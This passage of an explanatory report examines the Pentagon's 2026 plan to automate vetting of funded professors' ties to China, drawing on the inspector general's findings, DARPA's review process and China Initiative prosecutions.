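# The Pentagon's plan to use AI to vet funded professors' ties to China

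## What the Pentagon plans and whom it affects

In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, announced that it would find or develop software to check the university researchers it funds for ties to China and other rival governments, and to keep checking them while their projects run. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and the announcement uses that name in its title, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

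In *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, the investigative journalist Aliya Sternstein (2026) linked the plan to a staff shortage. The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had found that two overseers were too few to vet 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries. When Sternstein asked about additional staff, a Pentagon official pointed to the January order for automated vetting. Military Times published her story on 20 April 2026 and seven sister titles carried it, with copies of the same story still circulating in June.

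The finding itself was almost a year old by then. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) dates from 14 May 2025 and contains classified information, so the public can read only a redacted copy. Nor was the staffing gap the only source of the idea. In the House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* (2026), the committee counts automated vetting among its own recommendations that the Pentagon adopted. (The committee dates the order to 9 December 2025, the Pentagon to 7 January 2026.)

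### Who comes under review

The order affects university scientists whose research the Pentagon funds, such as a chemist with an Air Force grant or a computer scientist working on artificial intelligence with Army money. The grants pay for work that anyone will be able to read. The order does not concern holders of security clearances, which give access to secrets. A separate agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, screens those people.

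The review focuses on "covered individuals," the rules' term for people who contribute significantly to a project and are essential to it. The standard example is the principal investigator, the professor who leads the project. A graduate student who prepares samples would usually not qualify. Under the Pentagon's current definition, the university decides whom to designate, whereas the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the law behind several of these rules, leaves that decision to the funding agency. One award can have several covered individuals, so the number of people involved can't be inferred from the figure of 27,000 awards.

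### Why the research is open

Fundamental research is basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. The definition comes from President Ronald Reagan's directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which officials usually call NSDD-189. Soviet-bloc intelligence services were then collecting American technology, partly by targeting universities. But a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, co-sponsored by the Pentagon, concluded that open scientific communication had contributed little to the Soviet gains. Reagan's policy was therefore to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, agencies were to classify the work, and to decide this before making the award. They could not otherwise restrict unclassified research unless a statute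 provided for it.

Security reviews can serve a purpose even when research results will be published. *Federal Research Security Policies* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) says current policy is aimed much more at researchers' relationships and behavior than at the information they produce. A professor might pass on data before publication or sell substantially the same project to two governments, or a foreign sponsor might steer a laboratory's work. Measures against such conduct are known as research security. According to the same report, restrictions meant to protect national security can slow the science it depends on and may put off foreign-born scientists, who make up more than a fifth of the US scientific and technical workforce.

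The Pentagon's official position is that it encourages its researchers to collaborate internationally and asks them in return to disclose their funding and collaborations. A Pentagon official named Day described this position at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025).

### From proposal to progress report

Disclosure starts with the proposal, when each covered individual submits a biographical sketch, with jobs and affiliations, and a list of "current and pending support", the research money the person has and has applied for. The Pentagon and five other federal agencies now use common forms for this, according to the Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). Applicants to the Pentagon must also certify that they take no part in a malign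 foreign talent recruitment program, a term explained below.

The Pentagon's branches run their own reviews. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology, program security officer Jesse Watkins (2024) explained the procedure to university officials in *DARPA Fundamental Research Risk-Based Security Reviews Policy and Process*. Analysts first triage the forms of everyone who applies for a DARPA grant or cooperative agreement. They compare each form line by line with the person's public CVs and biographies and note every difference. They check the person's papers for co-authors, funders and affiliations that suggest a foreign tie, and search for patents that grew out of US-funded work but were first filed abroad. If they find something, they investigate further, including in saved copies of foreign web pages.

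Meanwhile, the technical staff decide which proposals they would like to fund. The analysts complete a full assessment only for those proposals and write it up as a memo for the program manager. Much of this work is clerical comparison, which is the part of the job software could most plausibly take over.

The analysts check what they find against a table of risk factors called the decision matrix. The current version is the Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026).

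The foreign countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For example, a professor who accepted a grant from a Chinese provincial government two years ago has received money from a country of concern.

In a malign foreign talent recruitment program, a foreign sponsor offers a researcher something of value, such as a salary, laboratory funds, free travel or just an honorary title. In exchange, the researcher does or accepts one of nine things that Congress listed in the CHIPS Act, such as transferring unpublished research without authorization or hiding the arrangement from the home university. The sponsor must also be in a country of concern or on a Pentagon list. For example, an American professor's paid summer job at a Chinese state university meets the definition if the contract obliges the professor to recruit doctoral students into the same program. Without that obligation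 or any of the other eight, the job does not meet the definition, although the pay still counts as Chinese funding.

Restricted-entity lists name foreign organizations that the US government considers risky to deal with. The Pentagon calls them "Prohibited Entity Lists", and there are now thirteen, up from four in the previous matrix, according to Michigan State University's faculty guide, *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*. They include Treasury sanctions, Commerce Department export lists, and the Pentagon's own Section 1286 list of foreign institutions and talent programs that it regards as threats to the research it funds. A tie to a listed organization can arise easily. In Michigan State's example, a postdoctoral researcher does the work in Michigan, then takes a job at a listed institution abroad. If the paper gives the new affiliation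 instead of the old one, the American co-author has a connection that the Pentagon will want resolved.

Mitigation is a condition on the award that reduces the risk and lets the work go ahead. Watkins described a researcher who had several active affiliations with entities connected to the Chinese government and received funding from them. The program manager wanted to keep the researcher, and the university agreed to review the person's collaborations every quarter and to vet any new foreign one before it began. In other cases, an institution may have to document that a researcher has cut a tie, or keep the researcher out of part of the project.

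When Watkins spoke in August 2024, DARPA used five ratings, and a more serious rating required a more senior official to approve the plan. The counts cover proposals that DARPA had judged worth funding.

| Rating | Who approved the plan | October 2022 to December 2023 | From January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | No plan needed | 331 | 219 |
| Mitigation suggested | Program manager | 26 | 1 |
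| Mitigation recommended | Technical office director | 7 | 2 |
| Mitigation required | DARPA's deputy director | 6 | 1 |
| Prohibited | No plan possible | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier period, 89% of the assessments required no action, as did 98% in the later one, and none in either period led to a prohibition. These figures come from one agency and predate the longer lists. The 2026 matrix also drops the two middle ratings, so a tie now bars the award, requires mitigation or needs no action. The longer lists and the new matrix will probably raise the share of researchers who need a mitigation plan, whatever software the Pentagon buys.

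After the award, researchers file progress reports, and once a year the Pentagon's branches must verify that nobody named in them takes part in a malign talent program. Between these annual checks, the Pentagon depends largely on researchers and universities to report changes. "Continuous monitoring", the other half of the January order, would presumably fill that gap.

### Espionage, non-disclosure and lawful collaboration

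Public debate about scientists and China tends to lump together very different kinds of conduct. Espionage here means passing protected defense information or trade secrets to a foreign government. It is a serious crime, and people who commit it are unlikely to disclose it on a CV or in a paper's acknowledgments.

Failure to disclose breaks the funder's rules and is sometimes a crime. The best-known case is that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard nanochemist. A jury found him guilty after he lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese talent program and made other false statements, according to C4ISRNET, one of the outlets that carried Sternstein's story. He was not convicted of spying, though even Sternstein's story blurs the distinction. Its opening contrasts "a scientist-spy" with a professor who publishes AI safety studies, and the word "spy" links to a Justice Department announcement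 of false-statement charges against a Harvard professor.

Omissions can also be innocent. In the DARPA case above, the researcher left some information off the form because of its page limit, and part of the remedy was to let him attach extra pages. A computer that compared his form with his publications would have found the same kind of gap that deliberate concealment leaves.

Some collaborations are lawful and open, such as when an American physicist co-authors a paper with a colleague in Shanghai and reports the connection to the Pentagon. Under the Department of War's matrix, co-authorship alone is not enough to deny funding, and an international collaboration that involves none of the risk factors needs no mitigation. If the colleague's university is on one of the thirteen lists, the physicist will need a mitigation plan, but the Pentagon's reviewers should still not reject the proposal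 for that reason.

Even a professor who has hidden nothing and may have broken no law can be refused money, though. If the professor proposes to do the Pentagon-funded work with a listed university, the Pentagon cannot pay for it without a waiver. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing, and so is a flag from a screening tool. Such a tool can detect a tie, or a mismatch between a tie and a form, but it takes a separate inquiry to establish whether the mismatch comes from espionage, dishonesty or a page limit.

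### What was not public in April 2026

In its January announcement, the Pentagon said it would identify and develop automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable". This is more tentative than the opening of Sternstein's story, which says computers "will now screen" military-funded academics. The Pentagon's wording allows for the possibility that the tool did not yet exist, or that some parts of the department would never use one. The announcement also did not mention artificial intelligence, and software can match names on a disclosure form against a government list without machine learning. The association with AI comes partly from the story's headline and partly from the Chief Digital and AI Office, which was assigned to find the tools.

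By late April the Pentagon had not named a product or a supplier. An Asian American scholars' group quoted by C4ISRNET said the Pentagon had not told researchers what data a tool would collect and share. The Pentagon had released the new version of the matrix on 9 March, so the risk factors were public, but how a program would weigh them was not. Asked about this, the Pentagon replied that its standard practice is to "not provide specifics regarding the criteria and weighting for threat assessments", whether people or machines carry them out. It was also unclear whether any such system was already running. The Pentagon told Sternstein, in the present tense, that its approach "leverages advanced analytical tools to augment human expertise", but did not say which tools or whose records they had processed.

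## 2018 to 2022: The China Initiative and its effect on scientists

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program to prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage on China's behalf. The department ended it on 23 February 2022. Its cases against academics are the closest precedent for the Pentagon's plan, because investigators also searched professors' records for undisclosed ties to China.

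C4ISRNET counts 77 China Initiative cases, about 30% of which (roughly 23) concerned academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding. The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so the usual source for the total is a database that Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao built for *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021). Nearly 90% of the defendants in the database were of Chinese heritage.

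Few of the academic cases had much to do with espionage by the time they reached court. Professors who work on publishable research usually have no secrets to steal, and agents tended to find unreported jobs or grants in China instead. Prosecutors then had two main charges available, false statements and wire fraud. The false-statement law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the federal government, or in a matter under its authority, but only if the lie is "material", meaning it could influence a government decision. Wire fraud requires a scheme to get money or property by deception. Both charges depend on what the professor knew and intended, and on what the funder was deciding at the time.

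### Charles Lieber: a signed contract and a false answer

Lieber chaired Harvard's chemistry department and had led at least six Pentagon-funded projects since 2009, worth more than $8 million in total. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Robert Plumb, traces Lieber's connection to China to November 2011, when a professor at Wuhan University of Technology emailed him a contract to work as a "Strategic Scientist" for $50,000 a month, prorated for the time he worked there.

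In April 2012 the same professor told Lieber that China had selected him for the Thousand Talents Plan, its best-known program for recruiting scientists from abroad. Lieber signed a second contract, for three years, in July. It added about $158,000 in living expenses and $1.74 million for a joint laboratory and research. In return he was to publish and apply for patents in the Wuhan university's name, train its young scientists, and work at or for it at least nine months a year, while he held a full-time post at Harvard. By 2014 he was asking for half his salary in cash and half in a Chinese bank account.

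Harvard administrators discovered the laboratory in early 2015 because it carried Harvard's name. Lieber told them that Wuhan was using the name without his knowledge. But two years earlier he had signed a cooperation agreement on Harvard's behalf, without the authority to do so.

Pentagon investigators interviewed him on 24 April 2018. He said he knew of the Thousand Talents Plan but that nobody had ever asked him to take part. Two days later he emailed a colleague for the link to a Chinese Academy of Sciences web page that listed him as director of the Wuhan laboratory. He wrote that he had lost sleep over the matter and would not share any of it with government investigators "at this time". In January 2019, after an inquiry from the National Institutes of Health, Harvard relied on his account and wrote that he had never been in the program.

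In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts: two of making false statements, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report a foreign bank account, according to the Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*. The government asked for 90 days in prison. The judge sentenced him to the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution, according to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023).

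Prosecutors had a signed contract, emails about his pay, and his false answer to a direct question, so they didn't have to argue about the meaning of a form. A screening program might well have found the web page, but it would have had no access to the emails that proved the case.

### Anming Hu: a suspicion that changed its object

Hu was an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. In March 2018 the FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku began investigating him with what Sadiku called an "open source" search, which was a Google search, according to the news site NextShark. Sadiku had information that Hu belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan, but when he interviewed Hu that April, Hu denied it and Sadiku believed him. At the trial Sadiku admitted that he had wrongly accused Hu of spying for the Chinese military on the basis of false information, according to local reports cited by Caixin Global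 (2021).

The investigation continued anyway. Hu had mentioned his NASA grants in the interview, and Sadiku, who knew little about such grants, read up on them. Since 2011 Congress had barred NASA from spending money to collaborate bilaterally with "China or any Chinese-owned company". In February 2020 a grand jury indicted Hu on three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements, alleging that he had hidden a job in China to get NASA money.

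Hu did work for Beijing University of Technology. The trial record in *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2021) includes a contract with the university for 2016 to 2018, at about $4,700 a month for at least two months a year. Hu answered no every time his own university asked on its outside-interests form whether he worked for another organization.

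But he had done little to hide his connection with Beijing. His annual activity reports to his university listed a visiting student from the Beijing university and papers that named both institutions as his affiliations. He sent NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory a draft proposal with a letter from a Beijing colleague describing their "long-term collaboration". The laboratory's scientist told him to leave such letters out and didn't ask about the collaboration. NASA's investigator never read the activity reports, and Sadiku had not read all of them.

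It was also unclear what Hu had to disclose. Two months' pay came to about $9,400, and the university's policy listed payments above $10,000 as an example of a conflict of interest. The provost conceded that a summer job paying less than that would not be a conflict. NASA had issued guidance that its China rule covered Chinese universities, but prosecutors could not show that Hu had seen it. In its standard letter to NASA, the university stated that the rule did not apply to its faculty.

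The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and on 9 September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count. Varlan reasoned that even if Hu had meant to deceive NASA about Beijing, he had not meant to cheat it, because NASA had paid for research and received research it was satisfied with. Before the university signed the second NASA agreement, in 2018, its research administrator had lawyers ask federal agents whether she should, and the answer was to proceed. The prosecution looks especially weak because the email that delivered the signed agreement still became one of the wire-fraud counts.

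Another prominent case, against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, never reached trial. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022, admitting that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022).

### Did a jury convict only one professor?

C4ISRNET incorrectly reported that Lieber was the only professor found guilty by a jury. Juries found at least two other professors guilty of at least one charge.

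| Professor | Jury's verdict | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anming Hu, Tennessee | None; the jury deadlocked in 2021 | The judge acquitted him on all six counts |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Guilty on six counts, 2021 | Two days already served, home confinement, fine |
| Feng Tao, Kansas | Guilty on four of eight counts, 2022 | The trial judge overturned three, an appeals court the fourth |
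| Mingqing Xiao, Southern Illinois | Guilty on four tax and bank-reporting counts, 2022 | An appeals court upheld all four |

Tao's case began with a lie by a visiting scholar who was angry about an authorship dispute. She demanded $300,000 and threatened to report him as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later posed as other people to make further accusations. The FBI found no espionage, but it did find that Tao had accepted, or nearly accepted, a full-time professorship at Fuzhou University and hidden this from his employer. When he asked a colleague for advice on a half-time arrangement, he pretended the other job was in Germany.

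The last surviving count concerned a form that Tao gave his university in September 2018 with the disclosure section blank. Judge Nancy Moritz (2024), in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, assumed that the form was false but reversed the conviction because it could not have influenced any funding decision. Both federal funders had already approved his grants by then, and no further application followed. A dissenting judge thought it enough that funders want this kind of information when they award grants.

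Xiao, a mathematician, had received more than $100,000 for academic work based in China, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Mingqing Xiao* (2023). Agents first investigated his grant applications, then his finances. On the grant charges, the judge threw out two counts of wire fraud and the jury cleared him of making a false statement, as the Daily Egyptian's *SIUC math professor accused of grant, tax fraud gets mixed verdict* (2022) reported. He received a year's probation for not declaring a Chinese bank account.

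More accurately, Lieber is the only one of these professors whose jury conviction for lying about a Chinese tie still stands. Counting only jury verdicts also leaves out guilty pleas. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to making false statements about his Chinese ties in connection with federally funded research, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. His case also counts against the same story's looser summary that the government charged dozens of scientists and dropped nearly all the charges.

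### The government's case, and why it stopped

Despite the acquittals, some of the ties that investigators alleged were real. Lieber, Hu and Xiao all had paid work in China, and Tao was recruiting a research team for Fuzhou. Lieber said his Chinese bank account held about $200,000 in 2014 and 2015, and he reported none of it, though the law required him to. An agency that pays for a professor's time has good reason to want to know if the professor owes nine months a year to a second employer.

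Some allegations were far more serious. A grand jury charged Yanqing Ye, a researcher at Boston University, with visa fraud, false statements, conspiracy and acting as an unregistered agent of China, in an indictment filed with the Lieber papers. She was allegedly a lieutenant in the Chinese army who had called herself a student on her visa application. According to the indictment, she gave a fellow officer her university login and, on a colonel's instructions, compiled a file on an American computer-security expert. No jury has tested these allegations, but they describe the kind of conduct the initiative was supposed to find.

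Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's national security division, announced the end of the initiative in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022). He still believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions, and he described the Chinese government as a threat that "stands apart" from the others. But he objected to grouping cases under the name of one country, which he said had contributed to a perception that the department applied a lower standard of suspicion to anything connected with China, or viewed people with family ties there differently. He also cited scientists' complaints that the grant cases were creating a "chilling atmosphere".

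Olsen said that in future academic cases his division would weigh the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material, and the connection to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected past omissions would be less likely to face prosecution, and funding agencies would handle more cases themselves through administrative action. The Pentagon's reviews are an example of this administrative approach.

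Jeffrey Stoff (2025), a former intelligence analyst who now runs a research security nonprofit, argued in Senate testimony that the initiative missed most of the threat, especially to early-stage research, because it focused on criminal cases. On this view, the government's defeats in court are weak evidence that the problem was small, since much of what worries Stoff is legal.

### What happened to scientists of Chinese descent

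The best-known survey, reported in *Caught in the crossfire* (Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities. They answered between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending. 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% intended to avoid applying for more.

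These numbers are good evidence that fear was common, but weaker evidence of what caused it. There was no matching survey from before 2018, frightened people had more reason to respond, and the pandemic had increased hostility toward Asian Americans. Scientists who thought about leaving also may not have left.

The same researchers also tracked scientists' actual moves through the institutional addresses on more than 200 million papers, and found a steady increase in Chinese-origin scientists returning from the United States to China. *Reverse Brain Drain?* (2024), a later summary from Stanford University, reported that departures rose 75% after the initiative began and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. But the rise had started years before 2018, while Chinese universities were growing richer and recruiting hard. The initiative may have sped it up, but the trend alone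 doesn't show how much of the later increase the initiative caused.

Studies with a comparison group give stronger evidence of causation. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American life scientists who had collaborated with scientists in China to those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After 2018, the output of scientists with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the others. General trends in science or international collaboration would have affected both groups. But the study was designed around the National Institutes of Health's own inquiries, which also began in 2018, so it can't cleanly separate their effect from that of the prosecutions.

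Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese research hinge on US coauthors?*, studied the initiative's effect on researchers in China. Those who had previously worked with Americans turned to other co-authors after the initiative began, and the average quality of their publications fell. Some supporters of the initiative might count that as a success. The finding suggests that the effect reached well beyond the few dozen people whom prosecutors charged.

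### Errors that software could repeat

Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, told C4ISRNET that China Initiative investigators had relied on proxies such as co-authorship, affiliation and nationality. They treated a shared paper as a sign of direct contact or shared data, and treated old ties as current. In his view, software trained on publication and affiliation records could inherit the same assumptions.

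The court records also point to errors a program could make that have little to do with publications. In Hu's case, the government produced a second Beijing contract, for 2019 to 2021, but no copy signed by both sides. A program that extracts job titles from documents could easily record it as three more years of employment. If the program had only Hu's outside-interests forms, it would find that they directly contradicted his first contract. If it also had his activity reports, it would find that he had repeatedly told his university about Beijing in those reports while denying on the forms that he had a job there.

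A program also has to apply a single interpretation of each rule. NASA's rule had at least two, the agency's and the one in the university's letter. Software built on the stricter interpretation would have marked Hu as a violator without showing that the people around him understood the rule differently. Dates matter just as much. Tao's blank form was worthless as evidence of a crime because of when he submitted it, but comparing it with his Chinese appointment would have shown only that the two did not match.

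Persisting after a false suspicion may be the hardest error to remove. The suspicions that opened the Hu and Tao investigations were false, yet in both cases agents kept looking until they found something else to charge. Continuous monitoring could lead to the same result with much less work if an early false alarm moves a researcher up the list for every later check.

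## 2021 to May 2025: Case-by-case reviews and the inspector general's findings

The Pentagon's own reviews developed during the China Initiative and continued after it ended. By February 2022, when Olsen said that funding agencies would handle more cases themselves, Congress and the White House had been adding rules for more than three years, mostly about what researchers had to disclose. A department-wide policy didn't require officials to review those disclosures for each proposal until 2023. When the inspector general checked the system two years later, much of the paperwork was missing.

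### Section 1286, from outreach to a funding ban

The oldest rule is Section 1286 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, an annual law that sets Pentagon policy. President Donald Trump signed the act in August 2018, three months before the Justice Department launched its China Initiative. The section was fairly mild at first. According to AAU, the research universities' association, it required the defense secretary to start an initiative with universities that do defense research, name an academic liaison and publish a list of Chinese institutions. Congress then amended it repeatedly.

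| Defense act | What Congress added to Section 1286 |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | Support for protecting academic researchers from undue influence and other security threats |
| Fiscal 2021 | A public list of foreign talent programs, and one of institutions in countries including China and Russia that engage in malicious practices or operate under military or intelligence direction; briefings for universities on espionage risks |
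| Fiscal 2024 | Notice to anyone suspected of knowingly engaging with a listed entity, an appeals procedure, a yearly certification of compliance, and a report on how the Pentagon was carrying out the section |
| Fiscal 2025 | Periodic examinations of research awards; no Pentagon money for universities that do fundamental research with listed institutions |

A public list gives a reviewer, or a computer program, a fixed set of names to compare with a CV. The 2025 amendment made a match much more serious, because a university could now lose its funding over a collaboration with a listed institution. The notice and appeal added in 2024 let researchers contest a suspicion without going to court.

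Reviewers also needed information about applicants. In a March 2019 memo, the Pentagon required its funding announcements to ask applicants for additional disclosures. Nearly everything that followed, including the plan for automated vetting, depends on what researchers report about themselves.

### What NSPM-33 and the CHIPS Act added

Section 1286 applied only to the Pentagon. In the fiscal 2020 act, Congress told the White House science office to set up an interagency group on foreign interference, theft and espionage in federally funded research. The group's work led to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, or NSPM-33, which Trump issued in January 2021, days before he left office. The memorandum directed all agencies that fund research to strengthen their protections.

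The Biden administration provided the details in guidance a year later. Agencies were to ask researchers for the same information in the same way, including domestic and foreign support, whether in money or in kind. Universities receiving more than $50 million a year in federal research funds were to run their own security programs, with training and with rules on cybersecurity, foreign travel and export controls. Congress had already passed the fiscal 2021 defense act, which requires applicants to every federal research agency to name their funding sources and holds universities accountable for making sure their faculty know about the requirement.

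Putting NSPM-33 into practice took years. The White House published draft common forms in August 2022, an interagency group finished them in December 2023, and agencies were ordered to use them in February 2024. As of February 2026, five years after the memorandum, AAU was still waiting for agencies to implement the requirement that universities certify their security programs. A program that compares researchers' forms across agencies and years will therefore find some mismatches that arise because the forms had different questions.

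The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 prohibits agency employees from taking part in malign foreign talent recruitment programs and requires researchers to certify that they don't take part either. The act also provides that agencies' policies on such programs should not prohibit activities related to international collaboration.

The certification should make a false answer easier to prosecute than it was under the China Initiative. Tao's last conviction was overturned because nobody who received his form still had a funding decision to make, and Hu's university had told NASA that the China rule did not cover its faculty. A professor who submits the certification with a proposal answers a specific question from the funder before it makes its decision. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the professor knew the answer was false, and the nine-part definition of a malign program leaves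 some room for honest mistakes.

Civilian agencies built up staff for this work. The National Science Foundation created a research security office in 2022, and in 2024 it committed $67 million over five years to a center that shares risk information with universities. The Department of Energy opened its own office in October 2022. AAU lists no comparable new office at the Pentagon.

### The 2023 review policy and who carries it out

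In June 2023 the Pentagon issued its policy on risk-based security reviews of fundamental research (AAU dates it to July). The policy required officials to assess the ties of the people named in a proposal, using an earlier version of the decision matrix, and decide whether to fund the work, fund it with conditions or reject it. The Pentagon also published a list of institutions and talent programs with the policy, about two and a half years after Congress asked for one in the fiscal 2021 act.

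These rules come from the office of the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who has broad responsibility for research policy across the department. The military branches and research agencies apply the rules. DARPA reports directly to the under secretary and relies on that office for guidance on protecting its programs, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Efforts by the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense* (2022). But the Air Force, Army, Navy and DARPA each award their own grants and keep their own files. DARPA seems to have acted before the under secretary's office did, since the assessments Watkins counted go back to October 2022, eight months before the policy.

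That 2022 evaluation was fairly favorable to headquarters. The under secretary's office had set up a working group on protecting science and technology, written standard templates for protection plans and designated priority areas for modernization. The inspector general's only recommendations concerned a plan for counterintelligence support at DARPA, and the evaluators closed them on publication because DARPA and the Navy's investigators had already acted.

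The evaluators examined how research programs were protected, particularly those with "critical program information", meaning technical details whose loss would undermine a US military advantage. They did not test whether anyone was reading professors' disclosure forms. A unit could have an excellent protection plan for a weapons technology without knowing who else pays the researchers it funds.

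### What the inspector general asked in 2025

Under Section 1223 of the fiscal 2024 defense act, the inspector general evaluated how effectively the Pentagon had "developed and implemented policies and procedures" to protect academic research from foreign influence and other threats, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The office issued its report, DODIG-2025-099, in May 2025 with two recommendations. The semiannual report gives no further details and lists the evaluation among those the office did not disclose to the public.

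Most of what is publicly known about the findings comes from C4ISRNET, whose sister title Defense News obtained the evaluation, and the Pentagon's response to a draft, through an open records request. C4ISRNET calls the evaluation "recently-declassified", which goes a little too far, since the DoD Office of Inspector General has released only the redacted copy. (The office's web page also still says that no redacted version is available.)

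### Two overseers and 27,000 awards

In their best-known finding, the evaluators wrote that researchers' disclosures went unchecked because the Pentagon had not "requested additional government full-time equivalent ..." to review them thoroughly and oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards. C4ISRNET reported that the existing staff consisted of two people.

The department almost certainly had more than two people vetting researchers, since DARPA's analysts alone completed 370 assessments in the fifteen months to December 2023. The two were probably the headquarters staff who were supposed to oversee everyone else's reviews, although C4ISRNET does not say which office they worked in. If so, a professor's forms may well have been read carefully at DARPA or carelessly elsewhere, and headquarters had little way of knowing which.

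The evaluators also faulted the Pentagon for not asking Congress for more reviewers. Congress might have refused, but the shortage was at least partly the Pentagon's own doing, and it had lasted long enough for an outside office to find it.

### Missing documents and skipped checks

The evaluators also checked a sample of funding transactions for the documents that should accompany them, which can reveal a scientist's foreign income, outside employers and other possible conflicts. About 80% of the sampled Air Force transactions lacked such documents.

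The 80% figure describes Air Force transactions, and one award can involve several of them. C4ISRNET gives no equivalent figure for the Army or Navy, and it does not report how many transactions the evaluators sampled or how they chose them. Multiplying 80% by 27,000 awards would therefore produce a meaningless number. Still, even in a small sample, a gap that large is hard to explain by a few misplaced files.

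The other lapse came after the award. The Air Force and DARPA told the evaluators that they had not done the required annual check for banned talent programs.

DARPA's admission is the more surprising because its analysts closely compare an applicant's form with public CVs, but they do this before DARPA pays. A professor who joined a Chinese program in the second year of a grant would have passed that review honestly, and without the annual check the agency might not look again until the next proposal. Lieber also signed his Thousand Talents contract after his Pentagon funding had begun. A yearly check might not have caught him, since he lied when investigators asked, but the Pentagon would have raised the question well before 2018.

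The House Select Committee on China later accused the Pentagon of not monitoring grants at all after awarding them, even when it had required mitigation, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's committee determines DOD fails to protect taxpayer-funded defense research*. That is broader than the lapse C4ISRNET reports from the inspector general's evaluation, which found that two organizations had skipped one required check. If the committee is right, DARPA may have relied on universities' word that they were meeting the conditions it attached to awards, such as a quarterly review of a researcher's collaborations.

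### Exposure is not theft

The evaluators concluded from these findings that Pentagon organizations working with universities "could be at an increased risk of exposure to foreign influence". The evidence supports this cautious conclusion. An office can't spot a scientist's second employer in Wuhan from a disclosure it doesn't have, and it can't learn that the scientist has since joined a talent program if it skips the annual check.

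The reported findings do not include any stolen research or any project steered by a foreign government. The evaluators were assessing policies and procedures, and a missing form is not evidence about the person who should have filled it in. The Pentagon evidently did not know how much harm had occurred, because its January 2026 order called for a year-long "damage assessment" of selected research transactions. The lack of reported theft or interference doesn't show that the research was safe, because officials who did not collect or read the disclosures would have missed many of the harmful ties along with the harmless ones.

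A missing document may not be the professor's fault. The professor may never have filed it, but it's also possible that the university failed to pass it on, the Air Force stored it somewhere else, or the award predates the requirement. The published findings don't separate these explanations, and only the first points to the researcher. Under the China Initiative, a gap in the record was often the start of a case against a professor, but here the gap was in the government's own files. A screening tool that treated an empty field as a warning sign would cast suspicion on scientists the Air Force funds because of its own bad filing.

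### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon had apparently decided how to respond to both recommendations by 30 September 2025. In its semiannual report, the DoD Office of Inspector General marks evaluations that still await a management decision, and it did not mark this one. The Pentagon may have rejected either or both recommendations, and the public summary does not quote them.

In April 2026 the Pentagon told C4ISRNET that it was aware of the findings and that "the impacted directorates" were working with the under secretary's office "to address the items identified". It gave no deadline and did not say whether the Air Force had recovered the missing documents or whether the annual checks had begun.

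The Pentagon's answer on staffing is automated vetting, which could plausibly help a small staff get through a large number of disclosures and run a yearly comparison against a list of talent programs with little effort. But it can't help with forms that nobody collected. For the Air Force files, the common database of research grants, the simplest part of the January order, may be more useful, provided that someone makes the branches fill it in.

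## September 2025: The House committee's AI-aided count of papers with Chinese partners

The inspector general had looked for forms missing from the Pentagon's files. Less than four months later, a House committee approached the problem from the other end and searched published papers for signs that Pentagon-funded researchers were working with China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Fox in the Henhouse* came out on 5 September 2025. (The House Select Committee on China is the same body under a shorter name.)

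The committee found about 1,400 papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese partners. Just over half involved at least one partner in what the committee calls China's "defense research and industrial base". Like the screening that the Pentagon now wants to automate, the committee's count started with a database and ended with a list of suspicious ties.

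### How the committee found the papers

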